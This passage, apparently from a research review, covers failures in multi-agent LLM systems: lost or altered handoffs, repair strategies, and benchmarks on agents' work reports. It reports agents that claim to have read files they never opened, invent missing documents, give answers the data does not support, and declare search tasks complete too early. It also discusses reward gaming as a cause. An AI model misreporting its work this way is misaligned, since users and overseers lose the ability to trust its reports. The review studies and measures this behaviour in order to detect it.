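Ordinary software can detect when an expected message doesn't arrive, but it continues when a message arrives with half its content, so the receiving agent has to notice the gap. The search agent's report on eight of eleven years belongs in the first row of the table.

The 76.2% figure probably overstates how often a user would get a wrong answer. In tasks that depended on evidence, a run could count as a failure because the expected evidence hadn't arrived, even if the answer was right. In the run where the verifier accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence, for example, the agents' answer was correct but the run counted as a failure.

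The overall figure of 20.7% also depends on the mix of faults the experimenters chose. If each fault's rate of silent failure stayed the same, but half of all failures came from missing content and half from lost handoffs, 38% of failures would be silent. If missing content caused only one failure in twenty and lost handoffs caused the rest, the figure would be below 4%. We can only learn which mix is realistic from records of systems in ordinary use.

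A visible failure can still ruin the task. On the administration site, a lost handoff made every matched run fail in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, with all three models. The system could at least disclose the gap, although doing so would not raise its score.

The damage from each fault also varied with the task. In the flat layout, altered content made 99.6% of the shopping runs fail but only 3.1% of the software repairs. Missing content made 53.0% of the shopping runs and all the software repairs fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses evidence. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, whereas a shopping task might already have succeeded on the website before altered evidence reached the final check. Some of the difference therefore comes from how the runs were scored.

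### Why a second path helped more than another model

In the flat layout, 53.0% of runs with a fault succeeded, compared with 3.3% in the sequential layout and 3.2% in the hierarchical one. Nearly all of this advantage came from runs with faults at the handoff. Changing from the sequential to the flat layout raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points when the handoff was lost and by 42.3 points when it was altered. When the fault occurred earlier, the difference was less than one point.

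The direct path branches off after the worker has collected its evidence, so the decision agent still receives a copy directly if the handoff to the verifier fails. But if the worker never receives its request, it has no evidence to send along either path.

Changing the model helped much less than switching to the flat layout. In the 1,408 cases that Zhou and colleagues ran with every layout and model, the flat layout turned 19.3% to 27.0% of failures into successes, while a different model did so for only 0.2% to 4.5%. The theory of Ao and colleagues would predict this, since even an ideal reader can't recover information that never arrives. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two fairly small Qwen models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest models would notice missing or altered content.

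The design of the experiment also accounts for much of the flat layout's advantage. The direct path carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so an intact copy was always available when a handoff failed. The result shows that agents can use such a copy, but not that a second path would usually provide one. If the search agent itself leaves out three years, both copies of its report will lack them. A direct path for raw evidence can also return bulky material to the orchestrator's context, which developers use specialists to avoid.

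The second path also did little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs with complete records, the flat layout failed far less often than the sequential one (32.1% of runs instead of 94.6%), but it failed silently almost as often (16.6% of runs instead of 17.6%). Just over half of the flat layout's failures were therefore silent.

Agents could sometimes recover without a second path by obtaining the information again. On the administration site, they read tables in a loop. Of 110 matched DeepSeek runs with a lost observation and no direct path, 82 later received another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that did not receive another table all failed. The loop had ended by the time of the handoff, and none of the matched runs with a lost handoff made another tool call.

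### Resending messages and fetching evidence again

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection in a separate experiment with 1,098 runs. The first protects actions by resending lost requests and ignoring duplicates. The second checks whether a message contains the evidence the task needs and fetches the evidence again if it doesn't.

Without protection, 106 runs failed. Resending requests rescued 72 of them and checking the evidence rescued the other 34, with no overlap. The lack of overlap makes sense, because resending a request doesn't repair an incomplete message, and checking the evidence doesn't carry out an action that never happened. With both protections in place, every run succeeded. In a smaller test on forum tasks with missing content, the evidence check raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without a fault.

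The protection stopped working when the fault also affected the recovery. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, before and after adding both kinds of protection.

| Messages affected by the fault | Sequential layout | Flat layout |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| Handoff and later attempts to recover the evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

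The blocked pages in the heat-deaths example are a similar case, since fetching them again would only produce the same refusal.

Checking the evidence was useful even in some runs that would have succeeded without it. In one set of runs with the flat layout, the final result was always right, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The direct copy had hidden the mistake. With the evidence check, agents no longer accepted the incorrect evidence, and the success rate stayed the same.

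Fetching evidence again only after a failed check also took fewer web requests than fetching it again every time. In runs without a fault, it saved two requests per run, or about 13% to 15% of the total, with no loss of accuracy.

### Errors that later stages inherit

A wrong value does more damage when later work depends on it. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used earlier results. They wrote one of five faults into the prompt and checked whether the final number was right. They repeated the test with the same calculations presented as a loan approval involving an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

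| Fault | Arithmetic | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polluted context | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Premature action | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model recovered from tool errors by doing the calculation itself. It could do this because the task was arithmetic, whereas a search agent can't calculate the number of deaths reported on a page it can't open. After an ambiguous delegation, the model sometimes guessed the intended operation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the business roles made guessing easier, but the difference (12 successes instead of 9) could easily be chance. The fall from 30 to 21 successes after tool errors is less likely to be chance.

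Two other Claude models, the stronger Opus 4.8 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Both recovered from every tool error but never from polluted context or premature action. Opus got the right result in 3 of 30 runs with conflicting outputs. The success rate after ambiguous delegation ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 across the three models.

Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from three to seven stages. Tool errors never spread. For the other faults, the average number of later stages with a wrong value rose from 0.93 to 4.67. The three worst faults corrupted every later stage, or five stages in a chain of seven. This growth mostly follows from the design, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. If each calculation uses the previous result, one wrong number will normally make all later numbers wrong. In less rigid work, a later agent might not need the faulty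 value or might have another source for it.

Retrying didn't help with the three worst faults because the fault was still in the prompt. The model repeated its error, so the retry only delayed detection.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues told the model to detect and correct the problem and gave it the correct value from the earlier stage. It recovered in 67% of runs. With the same permission to correct errors but without the correct value, it recovered in 8%, about the same as with no special help. Telling the model to look for mistakes therefore helped little without independent information. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a second path helped only if it carried intact evidence.

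This experiment tested one model working through a staged prompt, with no separate agents or real messages between them. It supports the explanation of how errors spread, but its success rates may not carry over to an orchestrator with specialists.

### A wrong contribution and a missing one

A specialist with a problem may send the orchestrator a plausible error or a notice that it can't contribute. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied both situations in separate experiments. The researchers connected the agents in six different ways and gave them questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

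The first experiment changed a fact, such as a name or a date, in the material that agents received. Having several agents protected against the error when it reached only one of them, but not when it was in material they all shared. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received the false fact, depending on which of three Qwen models was used, and by 16 to 27 points when the false fact was in the shared material. With Qwen2.5-14B and a mesh of connections between the agents, an error in the shared material reduced accuracy from 38% to 8%.

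In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the instructions of one or two agents so that these agents returned only a placeholder notice that their contribution was unavailable. Accuracy with Qwen2.5-14B was about 17%, compared with 32% when all agents worked normally.

The experiments differ too much to show that an honest notice does more harm than a wrong fact. In the first experiment, the false fact was in an agent's input, and the agent could reject it or still do the rest of its job. The placeholder removed the agent's whole contribution, and in some runs it replaced the last agent's work, which left no answer. The grader also counted an abstention as wrong, so a system gained nothing by reporting that it couldn't answer.

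More importantly, the workflows were fixed, so no orchestrator could respond to the placeholder by delegating the work again. The experiment therefore left out both a second attempt and a disclosed gap, the two benefits of a flag in the failure-flag model.

Yu and colleagues tested a repair from outside the workflow. In each run, they restored one agent's original instructions, using several methods to choose the agent. Their own method selects the agent whose work has deteriorated more than the faults in its inputs can explain. With this method, accuracy rose to about 31%, nearly the normal level. In a separate test, it identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change.

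The method needs a fault-free run of the same question for comparison. Developers can produce one during testing, but a system in ordinary use would rarely have one, and if it did, it would already have an answer from that run.

### Matching the repair to the fault

If an orchestrator or its harness can identify what went wrong, it can choose a suitable repair. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tested this idea on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools. The system watches each step for signs of failure, classifies the likely cause, chooses a repair within a fixed budget, and verifies the result before continuing.

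The experiment injected seven kinds of detectable fault. The table shows how often tasks with at least one fault succeeded when the system simply retried and when it chose a repair based on the cause.

| Fault | Main repairs | Simple retry | Chosen repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Retry after a pause, use an equivalent tool, or plan around the missing one | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | The same | 64.4% | 75.3% |
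| Malformed output | Request a corrected output or use another tool | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Partial response | The same | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Schema drift (a change in the expected data fields) | Repair the arguments and issue the call again | 62.7% | 89.6% |
| Stale context | Fetch the information again or use another source | 73.1% | 100% |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source or ask for clarification | 85.7% | 100% |

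Over all tasks, including those without a fault, the system with chosen repairs succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. The choice of repair mattered most when few attempts were allowed. With one recovery attempt, chosen repairs succeeded 94.0% of the time, simple retries 85.3% and new plans 88.2%. With five attempts, all three methods reached at least 99%. In a test of the system's components, removing the step that classifies the cause lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

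These overall rates depend on how often faults occurred. Suresh Babu and Agrawal set the probability of a fault at each tool step to values between 0 and 0.5. At 0.3, a task with three tool steps has a 66% chance of at least one fault. A system that could not recover from faults succeeded on 80.4% of tasks when the probability was 0.3 or lower, and on 49.3% when it was 0.4 or 0.5. Neither success rate is an estimate of how reliable real tools are.

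Simple retries solved problems with stale or contradictory information surprisingly often, probably because the simulation determined separately for each attempt whether a fault would occur, so a second request could return a correct result. A real web page that is out of date will usually still be out of date when an agent requests it again.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a sharper difference when they tested single agents with faulty tools. For the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, automatic retries raised the number of timeouts it handled correctly from 3 out of 10 to all 10. Each timeout affected one call, so the retry reached a working tool. With outdated data, the number of cases the agent handled correctly went from 4 to 3.

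Retries worked in the timeout tests, where the fault was temporary, and failed in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where it stayed in the prompt. These results largely reflect how long each fault was designed to last. A practical rule is to retry after a timeout but look for another source after a refusal or an outdated result.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the repair rules, so the faults may have been unusually easy to match with a repair. In a small test with a live model choosing the tools, all three recovery methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so that test couldn't show which was best.

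### Plausible wrong results

These repairs can begin only after something detects a fault. In a separate experiment, Suresh Babu and Agrawal replaced some correct tool results with plausible wrong ones that produced no error. Without a verifier, between 13.2% and 17.6% of final outputs were wrong with no warning, compared with none when a verifier was used.

The verifier's perfect record is weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary use. It checked results against each task's own success criteria, and an orchestrator usually lacks such a reliable standard for what counts as correct. With the live model, the verifier made a difference in only one of 30 runs.

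Mazumder and Lia tested whether agents notice such problems without a special verifier. They gave five agents ten scenarios for each of twelve kinds of fault. On average, the agents responded properly to visible tool problems, such as timeouts and refusals, in 8.6 to 10 of the 10 scenarios. For outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, the averages were 4.2 to 5.2.

In one scenario, the user asked for the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion together with the year. Three of the five agents presented this as the current population. The other two noticed the date and gave a figure of about 1.43 billion for 2024.

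A search may miss something that exists, so an agent shouldn't treat an empty result as proof of absence. The agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro handled 9 of 10 such cases properly, while those using GPT-4.1 mini and Llama handled one each. Mazumder and Lia wrote these scenarios themselves and describe their findings on faulty data as a hypothesis, but the differences between the agents are large.

An agent that accepts a wrong result may have ignored evidence against it or may never have looked for any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases in simulated airline customer service. When an agent tried to change a booking, the tool reported success but left the booking unchanged. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

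Models differed greatly in how often they checked the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it before using the result in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it and relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

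Injecting the fault shows that the false report led to false statements, but the success rate alone does not show why the agents believed it. In 84 of the 101 cases, the agent had no contrary evidence when it first used the result, so requiring it to reread the record would address those cases directly. The other 17 would require an agent that takes contrary evidence seriously. The same distinction matters when an orchestrator accepts a specialist's faulty report, though these tests involved only single agents.

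### Finding the fault in the logs

Developers often have only a log to help them work out why a run failed. To test whether a log is enough, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent systems. They removed all signs of the injection from the 250 resulting logs and asked five language models to identify the fault in each.

Each of the five models included the right answer among its top three guesses in at least 23 of the 25 cases with explicit tool failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model, did so in only 4 of the 25 cases with altered tool outputs and 1 of the 25 in which a safety check had wrongly approved a request. Its first guess was right in 24.8% of all cases.

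Three of the smaller models also received the log of a run with the same input and no injected fault. This helped them recognise delays and unusually long outputs but not altered content or wrongly approved requests. More capable models might do better, but a plausible wrong value can leave nothing unusual in a log. Studies of logs from running systems may therefore underestimate how common such silent failures are.

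## Measurements of false and incomplete reports

Other researchers compare agents' final reports with the records of their work to find out how often agents send false or incomplete reports without an injected fault. In one large test of this kind, agents that had skipped part of a review hid the omission about four times out of five.

Most of the agents in these studies reported to a person, not to an orchestrator. Specialists run on the same models and often in the same harnesses, so they probably misreport their work too, though not necessarily at the same rates.

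### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test with five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of an infrastructure configuration (100), a decision on whether to release a payments service (221), a review of mathematical proofs (240) and a work plan for a software team (519). All the tools work and no files are missing. Each collection fits into the context of every proprietary model in the test, so those agents could read every file. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

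The measurement works like this:

1. Before the runs, a program lists the lines in each file that appear in no other file.
2. After a run, the program looks for those lines in the tool results. A single line is enough for a file to count as touched, whether the main agent or a specialist read it.
3. If any file is untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) reads the agent's final message and saved report, together with the list of untouched files. It decides whether the agent overclaimed, omitted the gap or admitted it.

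In mid-2026, twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, mostly because the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything.

| Model | Touched every file | Overclaimed (share of incomplete runs) | Omitted the gap (same) | Admitted the gap (same) |
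|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
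| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All runs | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports misled more subtly by leaving things out. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had left 85 of them unread. In one run, Claude Opus 5 gave a better report, which listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and named the 113 unread ones in the largest folder as the main gap in its review.

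Some of the omissions are easier to defend, because a good one-page brief may not require opening every file and a targeted search can be a sensible way to work. But more than half of the incomplete reviews contained an overclaim, which a targeted search doesn't excuse.

The measure of reading also misses some false reports. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the unique lines, but it still passed if it said it had read those files in full.

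Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a report overclaimed or merely omitted the gap. The high agreement rate doesn't rule out errors that the judge makes every time.

The largest limitation is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% and 80.4% figures therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent with a short task may well do all of it. Smyth and colleagues also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have affected how Anthropic's models compare with the others.

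### What the unread files contained

Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Runs that overclaimed missed 58.2% of these defects, runs that omitted the gap missed 42.0%, and runs that touched every file missed 32.4%.

The runs that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%. Many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were unusually hard to find, so the four figures partly reflect differences between tasks. Honest agents did not do better work here, but their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest. Users whose agent claimed to have checked every file had no reason to look further.

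Whether agents had read the evidence mattered far more than how the report was worded. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. When they missed a defect they had read, they sometimes described the text they expected rather than the actual text. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and said it had checked it line by line. Measuring which files an agent opened cannot detect this kind of false claim.

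### Delegation improved the work more than the reports

Smyth and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on delegation with six of the models, the three from Anthropic and the three from OpenAI. The prompt required the agent to use specialists for substantive parts of the review in 600 runs and forbade this in another 600, with everything else kept the same. The counts in the last two rows of the table were calculated from the published percentages.

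| | Without specialists | With specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that overclaimed | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews (of 600) | 276 | 183 |
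| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap (of 600) | 66 | 12 |

Specialists clearly improved the reviews. They also reduced the number of misleading reports by a third, because more reviews were complete. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that stayed incomplete did not disclose the gap, so the user was very unlikely to find out about it.

The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't prove that delegation makes the same agent less honest. The two groups of incomplete reviews differ, because delegation led to many complete reviews that would otherwise have had gaps. The remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook. An orchestrator may also not know about a gap that arose in a specialist's context, whereas an agent working alone has its own tool calls in its context.

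The experiment can't show where the false claims began. A specialist may have told the orchestrator that it had read all its files when it hadn't. It may have reported a gap that the orchestrator then left out. Or the orchestrator may never have assigned some of the files to anyone. These cases look the same in the results because the coverage figures combine the reading of the orchestrator and its specialists, and the judge saw only the final output. The remedies are, respectively, checking specialists' reports, making the orchestrator pass on warnings, and comparing the assignments with the full list of files. Smyth and colleagues do quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can relay specialists' claims without verifying them.

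An orchestrator can report a delegated review well. In one run of the infrastructure check, Claude Fable 5 caught the planted defect and told the user which parts it had read itself and which it had given to a specialist. It also said it had verified the specialist's main findings before including them.

### Broken tools and missing files

OverclaimBench tests whether agents finish work that they could finish. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents report when the work is impossible, a situation closer to that of the search agent in the heat-deaths example. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 200 tasks with a broken tool, an unsuitable file or a missing one. They call an agent deceptive if its report makes the task look more successful than the record does. As in OverclaimBench, the definition doesn't depend on intent.

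| Situation | What the agent did | Average of eleven models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Didn't report the failure | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is next to it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | Didn't report the failure | 72.0% | 72.5% |
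| The file doesn't exist online | Didn't report the failure | 60.7% | 0% |

From their logs, the agents often appear to have had the relevant information. In one case, an agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

In 45% of the tasks in which the file did not exist, the agent invented the document, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it had downloaded it. This count is conservative because Guo and colleagues classed an invented file as honest if the agent labelled it as synthetic anywhere, as GPT-5 consistently did. Invented files are a particular danger for an orchestrator that receives only a reference to a specialist's file. In the heat-deaths example, an orchestrator could discover three missing years by counting the rows, but this check would not detect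 invented data for those years.

These results look much worse than those of Mazumder and Lia, whose agents responded properly to visible tool problems in at least 8.6 of 10 scenarios on average. The studies used different models and defined a proper response differently, but the required answer format may also matter. In many of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to choose one of several options or return its answer as a small data structure. When they removed this requirement for three models, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

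Developers seem to encourage made-up answers when they make specialists fill in a fixed format that has room for an answer but not for a failure. Guo and colleagues didn't test the obvious fix, which would be to add a field for missing data.

Agents hid failed downloads a little less often when their assignments were shorter. The download tasks normally included a second task, such as analysing the downloaded document. Without it, the share of agents that hid the failure fell by 2.5 to 20 percentage points. Removing hints about the document's content made little difference.

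### Search agents that stop too early

A search agent can also return an answer after checking only part of what the user asked for. To test this, Ko, Kim and colleagues collected 215 questions whose answers must satisfy at least three independent conditions (*When Is Enough Not Enough?*, February 2026). A judge model followed each search step by step. For every candidate answer and condition, it recorded whether the search results supported the condition and whether the agent treated it as satisfied.

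Even the best of the search agents returned an answer with at least one unsupported or contradicted condition in 52.1% of cases. The worst did so in 94.9%. Ko and colleagues call this illusory completion and distinguish four patterns. They illustrate them with a search that settles on the singer Drake:

- **Bare assertion:** the agent states that Drake meets a condition, but no search result supports this.
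- **Overlooked refutation:** a search result shows that he fails a condition, and the agent doesn't react.
- **Stagnation:** the agent repeats similar searches, learns nothing new and stops.
- **Premature exit:** the agent answers without ever considering one of the conditions.

Of all the answers from Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent in the test, 19% were correct but counted as unverified. A model may have learned some facts in training, so a missing search result doesn't always mean that the agent guessed. But an orchestrator that receives only the answer can't tell a learned fact from a guess. The judge seems fairly reliable on this task, as human reviewers agreed with 93% of its verdicts.

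Tests with newer models give similar results. *CAVEAT* (2026), a shopping benchmark from September, reports that agents often state that they have searched enough, whether or not they have searched widely. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it had bought a product from the first of 88 pages of results.

*BABA-Bench* (October 2026) required agents to resolve patients' cases over many steps. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. This rate is lower than those in OverclaimBench partly because the 717 summaries include those from agents that had finished.

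*BABA-Bench* also shows why a harness would miss most of these failures. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished, and 219 reached the limit on actions. A harness can mark runs that reach the limit as partial, as Claude Code does at a turn limit, but an agent that stops too early looks the same to the harness as one that has completed the task.

### Reports from real coding sessions

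Benchmarks don't show how often agents misreport in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the earlier part of its session. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%), and two or more in 100 of those.

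The rate may be too low, because Yang and colleagues left out claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the record. It also covers more than unfinished work. In a separate collection of 339 problematic claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, while the rest misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong object or gave a faulty technical explanation. In each case a user had objected and the agent had conceded the point, so the proportions may differ for errors that nobody noticed.

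An agent can do real work and still make a false claim about it. In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request hadn't changed. Because the tests really had passed, checking only the test results would not have revealed the error.

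In another case, a false claim began with the main agent. An audio program was silent, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. That caution was appropriate, because no test had isolated the component as the cause. The main agent's final report nevertheless stated as fact that the component carried no audio. A single case can't show how common this is.

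After a user objected to a misreport, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half of the cases took less than 6 minutes. An orchestrator that doesn't object avoids this delay, but the error remains.

None of these studies gives a separate rate for data analysis agents, the figure most relevant to the heat-deaths example. The software tasks are a reasonable guide to some of the risks, such as a program that runs without errors on incomplete data, but they are less useful for judging the risk of a statistical claim that goes beyond its evidence.

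### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, both about training. Developers train agents by rewarding successful attempts, and the grader may be a person or a model that can't check everything. If the grader gives a higher score to a confident report of finished work than to an honest report of partial work, training will make the agent more likely to write the confident report. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent earns the reward without achieving what the reward was for.

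The other explanation applies even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that agents nearly always finished them. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then go together, and training could not teach the model which of the two mattered. The difference would appear only later, on tasks where the work is long but claiming to have done it is still easy. This would be an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

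The evidence for mistaken rewards is more direct. OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, its 2025 reasoning model, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, and sometimes less honest as a result.

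Other findings fit both explanations, since under either one an agent has little reason to make a false claim when the work is easy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, and Smyth and colleagues found that simple file collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. Training records could help to distinguish the two explanations. They should contain overclaims that earned high scores if mistaken rewards are the cause, but hardly any overclaims if the cause is goal misgeneralisation. Smyth and colleagues had no access to such records and didn't test either explanation.

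A more innocent explanation is that agents lose track of what they have done. Ko and colleagues suspect this in search agents, and some of their agents improved when they received a running list of unchecked conditions, which supports the explanation. It is less convincing for OverclaimBench, where agents that had seen under 10% of the material were roughly as likely to claim full coverage as agents that had seen almost everything. Losing count can't by itself explain why an agent that has opened one file of 240 would claim full coverage.

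Guo and colleagues add that harnesses may not make failures prominent enough. An error message is usually a short piece of text among many others, with no instruction about what to do next, so a model may treat it as a minor obstacle and carry on. The researchers didn't test more prominent errors, but an experiment with explicit instructions gives the idea some support. When the prompt told agents not to guess and to report any problem, hidden failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. An orchestrator should include such an instruction, which adds only a sentence to the task message, but it can't rely on agents to follow it, since these agents still hid a quarter to a half of the failures.

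### Checking claims against the record

An overclaim contradicts the agent's own record, so a reviewer can find it by comparing the report with the record, but the record may be very long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps with this comparison. It runs alongside an agent and saves every message, tool call and result. A model then groups these records into steps and links them, for instance to show that a command produced a file or that a test supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the evidence.

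In one of the two case studies, an agent running GPT-5.5 analysed hourly measurements of air quality. Its first program failed because a software package was missing, so the agent repaired the program and ran it again. A reviewer could follow the links from the reported daily pattern to the tables and the plot, and from there to the failed run and the repair. A table of missing values appeared beside the results. For the heat-deaths report, similar links would lead from the trend to a file with eight rows. The search agent's refused requests would appear only if the tool had also recorded that agent's session.

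Kim, Miao and Liu didn't measure whether reviewers find more false claims with the tool. They also warn that the model may group or link the records wrongly, so the links can help reviewers find evidence but don't establish whether a claim is true.

Yang and colleagues automated the comparison and measured how well it works. Their program, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report, look for evidence in the record and judge each claim. Its instructions include the types of false claim they had found earlier. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it only to find unfaithful claims.

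| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were really unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that a model can check reports at scale, and it suggests that detailed instructions matter a lot. The test treated the researchers' own annotations as the truth, and they acknowledge that these may share errors with the detector. Some of the detector's alarms were also pedantic. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't looked at it afterwards.

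This kind of check suits an orchestrator because the checker can read the specialist's long record in its own context and return only the doubtful claims. But it finds only contradictions between the report and the record. If a tool falsely reported that it had changed a booking, as in He and colleagues' experiment, an agent that repeated the claim would pass the check.

Ko and colleagues intervene earlier, while the agent is still working. After each search, their tool LiveLedger updates a list of which conditions the evidence supports, refutes or leaves open for each candidate, and the agent sees the list before its next step. With LiveLedger, an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b gave unverified answers in 49.8% of cases instead of 76.3%, and its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching reduced unverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but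 accuracy reached only 41.3%, and the agent needed 70.5 turns on average instead of 41.6.

The gain in accuracy is stronger evidence than the fall in unverified answers, because the same model maintained the list and later judged whether answers were verified. The agent had in effect worked from a list written by its judge. The benefit was also uneven. Tongyi DeepResearch, which had been trained for long searches, reduced its unverified answers only from 52.1% to 51.4%.

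For simpler requirements, a program can keep the list instead of a model. It can compare the files an agent was supposed to review with those that appear in the agent's tool results, which is how OverclaimBench measures coverage. The program could give the specialist the names of the unread files before accepting a report, or attach them to the report for the orchestrator.

### Training agents to admit failure

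After finding false claims in o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This should reduce overclaiming if mistaken rewards cause it, because the training corrects some of those rewards. It should also help if models overclaim because claims of finished work were always true in training, since it adds tasks that the model can't finish. Both predictions assume that what the model learns carries over to other tasks.

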